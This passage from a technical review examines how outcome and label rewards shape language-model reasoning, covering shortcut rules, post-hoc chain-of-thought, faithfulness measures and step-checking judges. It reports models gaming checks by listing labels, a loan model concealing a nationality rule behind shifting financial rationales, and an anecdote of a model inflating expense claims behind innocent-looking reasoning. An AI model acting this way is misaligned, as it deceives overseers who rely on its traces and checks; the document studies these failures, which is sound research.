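Shortcuts were much more common on the harder tasks, which fits Cruz and colleagues' finding about extractability. Copying the labels is about equally easy on every task, but finding the rule is harder on the harder tasks. GPT-5 nano could rarely find the rule on the hardest tasks and passed most of them by listing labels.

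Helff and colleagues say shortcuts are specific to models trained with reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. They found none in the models they classed as trained without it. However, they had to assume how OpenAI trained its closed models, and two OLMo models that had such training also produced no shortcuts. OLMo-3.1 had the same kind of training as OLMo-3, but for longer, so the amount of training may matter.

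Their controlled experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps. One copy earned reward for passing the ordinary check, and the other for passing a stricter check with the names changed. For the copy trained with the ordinary check, rewards under the two checks stayed close until about step 250. After that, its reward under the ordinary check kept rising while its reward under the stricter check levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. For the copy trained with the stricter check, the gap stayed near zero. Since only the reward differed, the ordinary check caused the shortcuts to spread, at least in this model on this task.

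NLI prompts don't contain the gold label, so a model can't copy it in the same way. But a label reward doesn't require a valid argument, just as the ordinary check doesn't require a general rule.

### A shortcut already present after pre-training

Models have some shortcuts before they are trained with rewards. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, studied six models of about 7 billion parameters that had been pre-trained to predict ordinary text but not trained to follow instructions. They gave each model 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and checked whether it preferred the right continuation, such as "frog" for the first and "dog" for the second.

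The models were right on 92 to 97% of the positive prompts, but on only 45 to 58% of the negative ones. In at least 95% of pairs, adding the word "not" moved the relative probabilities of the two answers in the right direction, but often not far enough to change the answer.

Zhou and colleagues traced much of the problem to attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one position in the text to another. Some heads in the middle and later layers promoted words associated with "amphibian" even when the prompt contained "not an amphibian". When they disabled attention from a chosen layer onwards, accuracy on negative prompts rose by 8 to 21 points, depending on the model. They chose the best layer for each model using the same prompts on which they measured accuracy, so these gains are probably a little optimistic. Accuracy still didn't exceed 69%, which suggests that the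 shortcut isn't the only problem.

To find out when the shortcut arose, they tested saved versions of OLMo-2 from different points in its pre-training. Accuracy on negative prompts first fell sharply, then recovered and levelled off. They infer that the shortcut heads could have formed early in pre-training, based on the accuracy curve and not on finding the heads in the early versions.

This shortcut differs from the one in older NLI classifiers, which treated "not" as a sign of contradiction. Zhou and colleagues didn't train their models with a label reward, so we don't know whether such training would strengthen or weaken these heads. But their results show that a model can have both a sound way of handling a word and a competing shortcut before label training starts.

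### Created, amplified or inherited?

In theory, a label reward need not change how often right answers come with bad arguments. When training includes a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$, the best possible solution has a well-established form, as *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) notes:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $R(x,y)$ is the reward and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two responses with the same reward, the exponential terms cancel:

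$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

So for each prompt, among responses with the right label, the share with bad arguments stays the same as in the starting model, like the 31% in the earlier three-label case. Real training doesn't reach this solution exactly, and each update affects many prompts, so the share can rise or fall.

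In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) found a case where models seem to have inherited a shortcut from before reward training. Zhang used GRPO to train models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to write programs, and rewarded them for passing about three tests per task. These tests sometimes accept wrong programs. The share of responses that were such programs was already at its long-run level in the first steps, and over 400 steps it stayed flat in two models and declined in the third. The models had produced the same wrong outputs before this training.

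Zhang identified the errors with a much larger set of tests, then audited all 2,821 rewarded cases from one model. Only about 48% were verified bugs, so a stricter check can also be wrong, as can a critic of a gold label. Zhang calls the evidence for inheritance exploratory and limits it to small models and short training.

In the rule-induction experiment, by contrast, shortcuts spread in the second half of training. This may be because listing the labels works on every task, as copying the hint did in the digit experiment by Moya and colleagues. In Zhang's largest group of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so reinforcing one would do less to encourage the rest. The two studies also differ in models, tasks and length of training, any of which could explain the result. If shortcuts spread more when they work on many tasks, a general habit of accepting loose entailments should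 grow more under a label reward than an isolated confusion between murder and manslaughter.

Even the shortcut's spread in the rule-induction experiment doesn't prove that training created it. Suppose a model takes an invalid step in one response out of 1,000. Over 10,000 groups of four responses, it would take that step about 40 times and could earn a reward each time. Even a small initial tendency can matter. *Wrong the Same Way* reports that Khalifa and colleagues found reinforcement learning more likely to produce cheating when about 1% of the earlier supervised fine-tuning examples demonstrated ways to cheat the check.

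Comparing a trained model with its starting model can distinguish some of these possibilities if both answer the same items many times. If an invalid step is equally common in both, the trained model inherited it. If the step was present before training and became more common, training amplified it. If it never appears in $n$ responses from the starting model, the comparison can't show that its rate was zero, only that it was below about $3/n$, with 95% confidence.

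The comparison also can't show where an inherited step came from, because the starting model may have been through several kinds of training. Tracing the step's origin requires saved versions from earlier stages, like those of OLMo-2. A step might also become more common for reasons other than the reward, which is why Helff and colleagues' second training run is useful.

Miralles-González and colleagues printed only one trace from each model per item, which is too few for this comparison. For the ferry captain item, someone could sample the untrained model 100 times and count how often it infers "suspected murderer" from a manslaughter indictment. If 20 responses did, the model was already making the inference before training, and the reward could reinforce it. If none did, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. To find out whether the gold labels made the inference more common,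 the researchers would also need to train a second copy of the model on labels that careful readers had corrected.

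## When the written reasoning does not carry the answer

Counting the invalid steps in a model's traces helps explain its labels only if the traces affect the labels. A model may choose a label first and then write an argument to fit it. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) calls this post-hoc rationalization and attributes it to training that rewards right answers whether or not they depend on the trace. When a model does this, correcting an invalid step won't change the label, and a valid trace is no evidence that the model had a good reason for the label.

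### Choosing the answer first

As a model reads a prompt, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether the activations just before the reasoning trace can be used to predict the final answer. They used five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and four tasks with two possible answers. For each task, they computed the average activations on training questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and on those it went on to answer "no", then took the difference between the two averages. They scored new questions by how closely their activations lined up with this difference.

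The accuracy measure was the chance that a random "yes" question scores higher than a random "no" question, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It was about 0.99 or higher for every model on spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where the model decides whether a conclusion follows from some premises. Logical deduction is the closest of the four tasks to NLI and the one where written reasoning generally improved the models' accuracy most. So the models seem to have settled fewer answers in advance when they needed to reason.

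Cox and colleagues also added the "yes" or "no" difference to the activations while the model was writing. This often flipped the answer, and more often than a random change of the same size did. Some of the traces that led to the new, wrong answers invented a fact, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. Others stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow. These look just like shortcut inferences, but the researchers had pushed the model towards the answer first. An invalid step in a trace can therefore result from the model's answer rather than cause it.

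A misleading trace can still change an early answer. When Cox and colleagues replaced the trace with dots, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they used a trace with a planted mistake instead, more than half of the answers about anachronisms changed in every model. They didn't train the models with a label reward, so these results don't show whether such training makes early answers more common.

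*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) reports results for one model, Qwen3-8B, on one question. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. They have to drive, because the car needs to be there. Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses, and longer reasoning hardly helped. In one trace, the model considered that the car might already be parked near the car wash, but moved on without settling where it was.

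Jo also used a second model that answers questions about another model's activations. Given the activations from just before the recommendation, it answered "walk" for 15 of 22 responses, including five of the six that ended in "drive". Jo calls this evidence preliminary. The second model is also sensitive to wording. On a control test, rephrasing the question raised its successes from 2 in 16 to 11 in 16.

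### Two measures of a trace

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) studied how training with an outcome reward changes the role of the reasoning trace. They developed one measure of whether the model uses its trace and another of whether a reader could get the answer from it.

Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) is the measure of use. Suppose a model answers question $q$ with a trace $t$ of $T$ tokens and an answer $y$. The researchers cut the trace after $k$ tokens, make the model answer immediately, and record the probability of its original answer, $p_k = p(y \mid q, t_{1:k})$. They compare this with $p_T$, the probability after the full trace, and average the differences over all the cuts:

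$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}\big(\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. For two probabilities, it is

$$\mathrm{JS} = H\!\left(\frac{p_k+p_T}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p_k)+H(p_T)}{2}$$

where $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence runs from 0 to 1.

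Suppose two models answer "entailment" to the item about Tom, Ana and Raj, and each writes a four-token trace. The table shows made-up probabilities for "entailment" after each token.

| Model | 1 token | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | Full trace | CIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses its trace | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| Settled its answer early | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.002 |

For the model that uses its trace, the divergences at the four cuts are 0.32, 0.28, 0.14 and 0, which average 0.19. Cutting the other model's trace makes almost no difference, so its score is close to zero.

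Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) is the measure of what a reader could learn. The researchers delete any explicit statement of the answer from the trace, which leaves $t'$. They give $t'$ to a second model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without, and tell it to follow the reasoning exactly. Call its answer $\hat{y}(q,t')$ with the question and $\hat{y}(t')$ without it. The score is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they differ:

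$$\mathrm{SR} = \mathbf{1}\big[\,\hat{y}(t') = \hat{y}(q,t')\,\big]$$

The trace "Tom is taller than Ana and Ana is taller than Raj, so Tom is taller than Raj, as the hypothesis claims" should lead to "entailment" with or without the question, so it should score 1. The trace "I will compare the heights in the premise with the hypothesis" doesn't indicate an answer on its own, so it would probably score 0.

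Both measures have limits. Sufficiency compares the second model's two answers only with each other, so a trace can score 1 even if both are wrong. Yu and colleagues call it permissive because a trace can also score well with some of its steps missing. Causal importance averages over the whole trace, so a trace whose first line determines the answer and whose other lines elaborate on it will get a low score.

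### What outcome training did to the traces

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles that a program can score. The tasks included geometry, ciphers, small sudokus and operations on grids of numbers. The researchers picked tasks the model could sometimes do before training, and used 20,000 examples for each.

Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency fell on 17. Final scores correlated with initial scores (0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency), so a model that started with vague or unused traces on a task tended to keep them.

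In the grid tasks, the model could become more accurate while its traces shrank to a plan. It would say that it needed to remove a column, replace the 8s and mirror the grid, but not write out any resulting grid. In a run with a different model, Llama 3.2-3B, the trace for one number puzzle ended up as "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from the prompt.

If the traces on such tasks don't contribute to the answers, a model should learn the tasks equally well without them. Yu and colleagues tested this by training more models to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the models trained with traces were about 5 percentage points less accurate, on average, than those trained without. On the other tasks, those trained with traces were 18 points more accurate. Low scores on both measures therefore do identify tasks where the traces didn't improve accuracy.

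Both measures reliably rose, however, on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. They also rose when the researchers trained on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy there went from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Yu and colleagues suggest that reward training improves the traces when a task can't be learned without better intermediate steps. This fits Wen and colleagues' finding that outcome training improved reasoning in competition mathematics.

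Model size may also matter. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model ended with low scores on both measures for most tasks. The 7-billion-parameter model ended with higher sufficiency on more tasks, though its causal importance was still close to zero on some. The researchers also tried Dr. GRPO on five tasks. This variant, which Miralles-González and colleagues used for NLI, produced much the same traces as ordinary GRPO.

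### Tasks with few labels

Yu and colleagues preferred tasks with many possible answers to tasks with two, and they didn't include NLI, so their results don't directly show what a label reward does. A label reward probably puts less pressure on the model to use its trace, because an NLI model can earn a lot of reward from guesses and cues in the wording, whereas a guess at the contents of a grid is almost never right.

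Having few labels also makes both measures harder to interpret. Suppose a model gives each of three labels an equal probability until the last token of its trace, and then becomes certain of one. The trace fully determines the answer, but its causal importance can't exceed about 0.46 on the base-2 scale, because the answer had a probability of one third from the start. With two labels the limit is 0.31, and with an open answer it is close to 1. Sufficiency, by contrast, can be inflated by chance agreement. A model that picks among three labels at random will repeat its own answer a third of the time, even if the trace contains no information about it. Anyone applying these measures to NLI would need to compare the scores with three-label baselines, not with the 0.15 threshold from ReasoningGym.

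### Expert traces and added rewards

Yu and colleagues found two ways to make the traces matter more. One was to train the model on good traces before reinforcement learning. They chose eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero and had a stronger model, o3-mini, write solutions as if teaching a student. They then used supervised training to teach the small model to imitate the reasoning but not the final answers. The table shows the approximate scores after reinforcement learning.

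| Expert traces | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without expert traces and reached 50 to 63% with the larger sets of traces. The starting model apparently could not find a good way to reason about these tasks by itself, so the reward had little good reasoning to reinforce.

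The other remedy needs no expert. The researchers added one of the measures to the reward for each response:

$$r = r_{\text{out}} + \alpha\,\mathrm{SR} \qquad\text{or}\qquad r = r_{\text{out}} + \beta\,\mathrm{CIR}$$

Here $r_{\text{out}}$ is the ordinary outcome reward. To save computation, they measured causal importance at only ten points in each trace. Setting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 1 worked best. Accuracy stayed about the same as with the ordinary reward, and rewarding either measure generally raised the other too.

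A model could earn the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its trace, since the second model would then have the question both times. Yu and colleagues checked for this by removing any paraphrase of the question from the traces and rescoring them, and sufficiency had still improved. But the added rewards carry no information about how to do a task, so they didn't reliably help where the starting model's accuracy was near zero.

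### Used, readable and still invalid

Neither causal importance nor sufficiency tests whether the reasoning is valid. Suppose a model picks its label by the invalid inference "The premise names Tom first, so Tom is the tallest." Its answer depends on the trace, so causal importance can be high. Sufficiency is also high, because a second model told to follow the reasoning exactly will reach the same label with or without the question.

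Yu and colleagues' examples include worse arguments. One task is to find the minimum number of swaps that would turn a string of 1s and 0s into an alternating one. A model trained with the sufficiency reward proposed two target strings that don't alternate, calculated 10 swaps for each, and concluded that the minimum was −1 "because both scenarios require the same number of swaps". On the same task, a model trained with the causal importance reward made up two long lists of numbers and answered 557. These traces contain more concrete steps than the vague plans from ordinary training, so a reader can at least see their errors.

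An invalid calculation can also reach the right answer. One MATH problem asks for the area of the region above $y = |x|$ and below $y = 3 - |x|$, which is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5) and an area of 4.5. After outcome training, the model wrote a trace that derived the contradiction 0 = 3, treated the region as a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), and calculated the triangle's area as ½ × 6 × 1.5 = 4.5. If the model took its answer from that calculation, the trace was causally important, and an outcome reward would reinforce the error about the region's shape along with the correct answer.

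For NLI, adding one of these measures to a label reward could make the trace a better guide to the model's decision without making the decision any sounder. It would still be useful, because a critic who found a bad step could be more confident that the step affected the decision.

### A loan rule the traces never gave

A trace can also affect the answer while concealing the reason for it. Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Do models say what they learn?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to approve or reject loan applications. The prompt told the model to assess whether the applicant was likely to repay, and each application listed age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. In the main experiment, the gold label depended only on nationality, with "approve" for every Canadian and "reject" for every American. They used GRPO with a reward for the right label and smaller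 rewards for the format.

The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps and followed it on 99.5% of 2,000 new applications. It mentioned nationality in 43.9% of its traces, compared with 42.8% before training, mostly while summarising the application and never as a reason for the decision.

In its traces, the model gave financial reasons instead of citing nationality, and changed those reasons to suit the decision. The researchers gave it two loan applications from a 65-year-old administrator whose expenses exceeded his income by $1,090 a year. The applications differed only in nationality. The model approved the Canadian's loan after writing that the deficit was too small to be a major concern, but rejected the American's after writing that the same deficit was a sign of financial strain. Someone who read only one of these traces might find it reasonable.

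Arditi and colleagues then tested whether the trace affected the decision. They took 1,200 responses whose traces didn't mention nationality, switched the nationality in the prompt, kept the trace, and had the model choose again. About 85% of the decisions stayed the same, so the decision mostly followed the trace. Nationality was still the real reason for the original decision, but it had acted through the tone of the trace's argument without being mentioned.

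One commenter on the post objected that this may be a weak kind of influence. The nationality could have determined the decision before the model wrote the trace, and the model could then have used the trace as a record of that decision. The commenter predicted that with longer or more varied training, the model would learn to use only the nationality. Another commenter pointed out that a trace ending with a phrase such as "likely to repay the loan on time" already contains the decision, so 85% is lower than one might expect.

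Further tests showed that the influence was spread through the trace. When the researchers let the model add to the old trace after the switch, 75% of decisions stayed the same. When they deleted the second half of the trace and let the model write a new one, only 37% stayed the same. They didn't test the prediction about longer training.

### When training changes the stated reasons

Arditi and colleagues repeated the experiment with other rules, based on gender, age, education, occupation or whether income exceeded expenses. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each trace relied on the relevant attribute. The model learned nearly all the rules, but for most of them its traces still fairly rarely relied on the deciding attribute. They name one exception, the rule to approve applicants whose income exceeded their expenses, which is a reason a sensible loan officer might give anyway. Training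 only modestly changed how often the traces relied on each attribute.

Traces that relied on an attribute became slightly more common with training if they had tended to reach the right label beforehand, and slightly rarer if they had tended to reach the wrong one. We would expect this from the averages that Wen and colleagues worked out, with "names the real rule" in place of "is correct".

One rule approved only applicants who spent more than they earned. The model learned to write that a small surplus left no room for debt and that a small deficit was nothing to worry about. The judge correctly counted these traces as relying on income, but together they absurdly treat a small deficit as safer than a small surplus. A judge can't detect this kind of inconsistency by reading one trace at a time.

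The loan experiment is an extreme case because no honest assessment of whether someone will repay could have predicted the labels, so the reward gave careful financial reasoning no advantage. By contrast, most NLI labels follow from the two sentences, so valid reasoning usually earns reward. The model had also been trained as a chat assistant, which may have made it reluctant to give nationality as a reason. The researchers describe the work as preliminary and tested only one model.

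### The vestigial reasoning hypothesis

*Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025), a blog post, suggests that traces like these arise because much of a trained model's reasoning is left over from earlier in training and no longer needed. Early on, a trace that states the real rule may lead to the right answer more often than other traces. Once the model can apply the rule without writing it down, such a trace no longer gets more reward than an irrelevant one, so training stops making it more likely. The traces then stay roughly as they were.

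Arditi tested this idea by making the trained loan model answer without writing a trace. Its accuracy was 73.6% with the original prompt and 81.3% with a prompt that asked only for a recommendation, compared with 99.5% with a trace. The post concludes that the trace is vestigial and attributes what it calls a small drop in accuracy to the unfamiliar format. But guessing would score 50%, so the model lost between about a third and a half of its advantage over guessing. The unfamiliar format may explain this loss, or the trace may still have helped the model reach its answers.

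The switching experiment also suggests that the trace was not purely vestigial, since the model's decision usually followed the trace when the trace conflicted with the nationality in the prompt. Both results make sense if the model could reach its decision in two ways, directly from the nationality and from the side its own argument favored. The two always agreed in training, so the reward did not select against either.

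Commenters raised several objections to the hypothesis. One suspected that useless text would mostly disappear if training penalised length and used only an outcome reward, and if the model were tested on inputs like those in training. The post's author agreed that a length penalty would probably work, but warned that the loan model might then write nothing, and that short traces might lead models to hide information in their choice of words. Miralles-González and colleagues required some explicit reasoning before each label, so their model couldn't have dropped its trace completely without losing reward.

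Another commenter asked whether the hypothesis applies to problems that a model can't solve without writing, such as a 20-line proof. The author replied that a model might learn to do several steps at once and still write out all 20 lines, which would make some of the lines unnecessary but not the whole proof. Many NLI items need only one short inference, which a model can probably make without writing, but others need arithmetic or several facts.

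A third commenter described an informal experiment in support of the hypothesis. A model that filed expense claims earned more reward for larger amounts but was penalized if it openly planned to lie. It learned to inflate the amounts while writing innocent-looking reasoning, and it kept inflating them when the commenter deleted that reasoning.

### Reasons and labels that come apart

In *Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Document Image Classification with Vision Language Models*, Jungo and Fischer (2025) found some reasons that did not match the model's decisions, unlike those in the loan experiment. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model to sort scanned documents into 16 classes, such as letter, form and budget. They rewarded it for choosing the correct class and for following a format that put reasoning before the answer.

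For one document, the trace ended with the description "possibly a ledger or a budget". The model then answered "form", although the gold label was "budget". Jungo and Fischer think the model probably gave more weight to features that budgets share with forms. If so, the trace left out what decided the answer. The Gurit Holding item in the NLI study has a similar gap between trace and label.

In one training run, the model began writing its answer before its reasoning, so the reasoning couldn't have contributed to the answer. It still sometimes did this after the researchers introduced a strict reward for putting the reasoning first. In some responses, it wrote its reasoning outside the required tags, gave the answer, and then copied the same reasoning into the tags.

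Jungo and Fischer also tested models trained on ten of the classes by making them answer without reasoning. For a model trained only by reinforcement learning, accuracy on those classes fell from 90% to 76%. But without reasoning, this model failed to follow the answer format in roughly a third of cases overall, so part of the drop may come from answers that the program couldn't read. Another model first learned to give the right class through supervised training, then went through the same reinforcement learning. Its accuracy was 88% with reasoning and 91% without, so it doesn't seem to have needed the reasoning to classify correctly.

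Yu and colleagues also used supervised training before reinforcement learning, but they trained on reasoning without answers, and their model came to depend on its traces. Jungo and Fischer's model, which was first trained on answers, didn't need its traces. The tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast suggests that a developer who wants an NLI model to use its reasoning should probably avoid training it on labels alone first.

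## Checking whether each step follows

A model's labels can depend on its traces even when steps in those traces are invalid, so developers need to check the steps too. People can read the traces, a second language model can judge them, or a program can translate them into logic and test them with a solver.

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reading | The source text, the trace and written guidelines | A verdict on each step or on the whole trace | It is slow, and readers may apply different standards |
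| Language model as judge | The same material, as a prompt | The same kind of verdict, within seconds | It misses errors and objects to sound steps |
| Logic solver | Formulas for the premises and the steps | A proof, or a case where the premises are true and the conclusion is false | The translation may be wrong or leave out background knowledge |

### What readers look for in a step

For *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) collected 160,000 traces in which ten language models answered questions about a supplied text. Some questions came from law school, business school and civil service exams, and others required combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. A step passes if the text supports every claim in it or the claims follow logically from the text. Pham and colleagues call such a step "faithful", but "supported" is clearer because they don't mean that the step reflects how the model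 reached its answer.

A language model described the errors in more than 30,000 unsupported steps, and the descriptions were then grouped into eight categories. The first four categories are errors of inference, and the other four are errors about what the text says.

| Category | The text | The step |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed reasoning | A group must be united to influence legislation | Being unable to unite is necessary for influence |
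| Wrong argument reading | An alliance fought against Napoleon | Napoleon belonged to the alliance |
| Rule violation | Berto does not go to Canada | Berto goes to Canada |
| Overreaching claim | Almost all advances in genetics raise ethical dilemmas | Every advance does |
| Groundedness violation | Nothing about where a film director died | He died in Rome |
| Contradiction | The French won the Battle of Borodino | The Russians won |
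| Confusion | Finland and the Netherlands use different words for a type of college | Both use the Dutch word |
| Evidence neglect | Gives the period when a building went up | The text doesn't give a date |

The reversed-reasoning example comes from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The text says that a group must be united to influence legislation, so a divided group can't. The model wrote that an "inability to unite is necessary" for influence, which reverses the condition. But it then drew the sensible conclusion that internal conflicts may make a large group ineffective. A reader who checked only the conclusion would miss the error, and a generous reader might treat it as a wording mistake.

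Pham and colleagues had pairs of trained annotators label 2,044 steps independently, and a fifth person settled disagreements. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of labels on which two annotators agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.82 for whether a step was supported and 0.75 for the type of error. These values are high given that the researchers deliberately picked traces on which three language-model judges disagreed.

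Of the traces with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still reached the right answer, though the rate might differ in an ordinary sample of traces.

NLI would need a looser standard that allows background knowledge. In one trace, a model used the fact that Bromma is a district of Stockholm, and the annotators marked the step as unsupported because the fact, though true, wasn't in the text. By that rule, "manslaughter is a form of unlawful killing" would fail too, although NLI readers are expected to know such things. Annotators who allow background knowledge have to decide which knowledge counts, and they may agree less often.

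### Judging the reasoning when the answer is right

Son, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization*, examined only traces that had reached the right answer to a mathematics problem. Their guidelines told annotators to assume that the answer was correct and judge whether the reasoning supported it. Each trace received one of three labels:

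- Valid: the reasoning is sound and contains no false claim.
- Self-corrected: the trace contains an error but openly fixes or abandons it.
- Spurious: an error remains, or the reasoning is too thin to support the answer.

A false claim doesn't count as corrected just because the trace stops mentioning it. In one example, a model correctly found that the minimum of an expression was 64. It then checked its work badly, got 203.5, called this "way less than 64", and answered 64 anyway. The annotation was "spurious" because the trace never corrected the false comparison.

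Son and colleagues applied these labels to 100 problems that four models with 1.5 billion parameters had all answered correctly. The annotator didn't know which model had written each trace. For the model trained with ordinary GRPO, 32% of the traces were spurious. Ding and colleagues found a similar flawed share, about 30%, after outcome training, also in mathematics.

Telling annotators to assume that the answer is correct keeps them from confusing accuracy with validity. This works well in mathematics, where the answer is rarely in dispute. But in the NLI example about the ferry captain, it would mean telling them that a manslaughter indictment makes him a suspected murderer. They might then look for a reading that justifies the inference, and they would have to mark the more careful trace as failing to support the target label. For NLI, it would be better to hide the gold label and ask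 annotators what follows from the premise.

### Rewarding agreement among responses

Son and colleagues also tested whether agreement between responses could help a model learn sounder reasoning. They first took 126 problems that a GRPO-trained model had answered correctly several times and, for each one, compared the correct response most similar to the others with the least similar one. The reasoning was spurious in 35% of the least similar responses and 22% of the most similar.

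They then added a bonus for agreement to the GRPO reward, a method they call RoAR. For a group of $K$ responses, the agreement score of response $i$ is its average similarity to the others:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s(i,j)$$

The similarity $s(i,j)$ gives equal weight to the words that two traces share and to how close they are in meaning, which a small language model measures. Only responses with the right answer receive the bonus. The method needs no judge and no extra responses, so training took about as long as before.

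With the bonus, the share of spurious traces on the 100 problems fell from 32% to 18%. In a separate comparison of models with 4 billion parameters, the share was 36% without the bonus and 29% with it. The first difference is probably real, but the second, a gap of seven points on 100 problems, could easily be due to chance.

The effect on accuracy is less certain. The smaller model's accuracy rose by 6 percentage points in the main experiment, but when Son and colleagues repeated the training with two other random seeds, it rose by 0.1 points in one run and fell by 0.9 in the other. The audit of the traces appears to have used the models from the most favourable run.

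A trace can also get a higher agreement score because of a shared mistake. One problem is to find the price of barley in a small country that trades freely at a world price of $1. At that price, people want three bushels and farmers supply one, so the country imports two. Two traces reached the right price, but the one with the higher agreement score repeatedly had the country exporting the two bushels, while the one with the lower score correctly used the word "imported".

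This weakness would matter more in NLI if many responses made the same loose inference. In the ferry captain example, every response that answered "entailment" would receive a bonus, which would grow with the number of those responses that treated manslaughter as murder. A careful response that answered "neutral" would receive nothing, however many others agreed with it.

### A language model as judge

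To check the human labels, Son and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol, a much larger language model, the same guidelines and the same 400 traces. It chose the same label as the human annotator for 317 traces, or 79%. The expected agreement by chance was 38%, which gives a kappa of 0.665.

The judge flagged 99 of the 114 traces that the human had labeled spurious, but it also flagged 55 others, most of them self-corrected traces whose corrections it didn't accept. Based on the judge's labels, the share of spurious traces was 42% with ordinary GRPO and 35% with the agreement bonus, which is half the improvement found with the human labels.

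Pham and colleagues tested a wider range of judges on their human-labelled steps. The table shows F1 scores averaged over the two sets of exam questions.

| Judge | Finding unsupported steps | Naming the type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84 | 73 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 78 | 58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76 | 54 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion, trained on GRACE labels | 65 | 53 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 40 | 19 |
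| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 37 | 29 |

The two untrained 8-billion-parameter models were poor judges. Wen and colleagues relied on a judge of that size, although they used a different model on mathematics traces. The GRACE test traces are also unusually hard, so these judges might do better on ordinary ones.

A judge's instructions also affect how well it finds errors. When Pham and colleagues removed the list of error categories from the prompt, Gemma's score for finding unsupported steps fell from 78 to 68. A related problem appeared in the theory-of-mind experiments, where judges gave the same traces nearly full marks for sticking to the story and almost none for logic.

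Developers can also use a judge's verdicts as a reward. Pham and colleagues trained a small judge on steps that larger judges had labelled, then used GRPO with and without an added reward for the share of steps that the small judge accepted. The table gives the percentage of steps that a separate, larger Qwen judge labelled as supported.

| Model | Before training | Reward for the answer | Reward for the answer and steps |
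|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 67.7 | 63.6 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 77.3 | 77.7 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 78.3 | 76.1 | 79.1 |

Rewarding only the answer improved accuracy at every model size but lowered the share of supported steps in two of the three models. Adding the step reward raised both accuracy and the share of supported steps. A Gemma judge gave similar results.

However, the small judge was trained on labels that Qwen and Gemma models agreed on, and models from the same two families gave the final scores. The trained models may partly have learned what those judges accept. The reward also depends on the proportion of good steps, so a model could raise it by padding. A trace with one bad step out of two scores 0.5, but adding eight harmless restatements of the text would raise the score to 0.9 without fixing the error.

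### Translating the manslaughter step into logic

A solver applies a stricter test of whether a conclusion follows. It adds the conclusion's negation to the premises and looks for a case in which they are all true. The step is valid if no such case exists, and any such case is a counterexample.

For the ferry captain, let $I(x)$ mean that $x$ faces an indictment for manslaughter, and let $M(x)$, $K(x)$ and $D(x)$ mean that $x$ is suspected of manslaughter, of an unlawful killing and of murder. Calling the captain $c$, we can write the premise and the relevant background knowledge as

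$$I(c) \qquad \forall x\,(I(x) \to M(x)) \qquad \forall x\,(M(x) \to K(x)) \qquad \forall x\,(D(x) \to K(x))$$

The formulas after the first mean that anyone indicted for manslaughter is suspected of it, and that manslaughter and murder are both unlawful killings. The trained model concluded $D(c)$, that the captain is a suspected murderer. A solver would find a counterexample in which $I(c)$, $M(c)$ and $K(c)$ are true and $D(c)$ is false. To make the step valid, the trace would need another premise, such as

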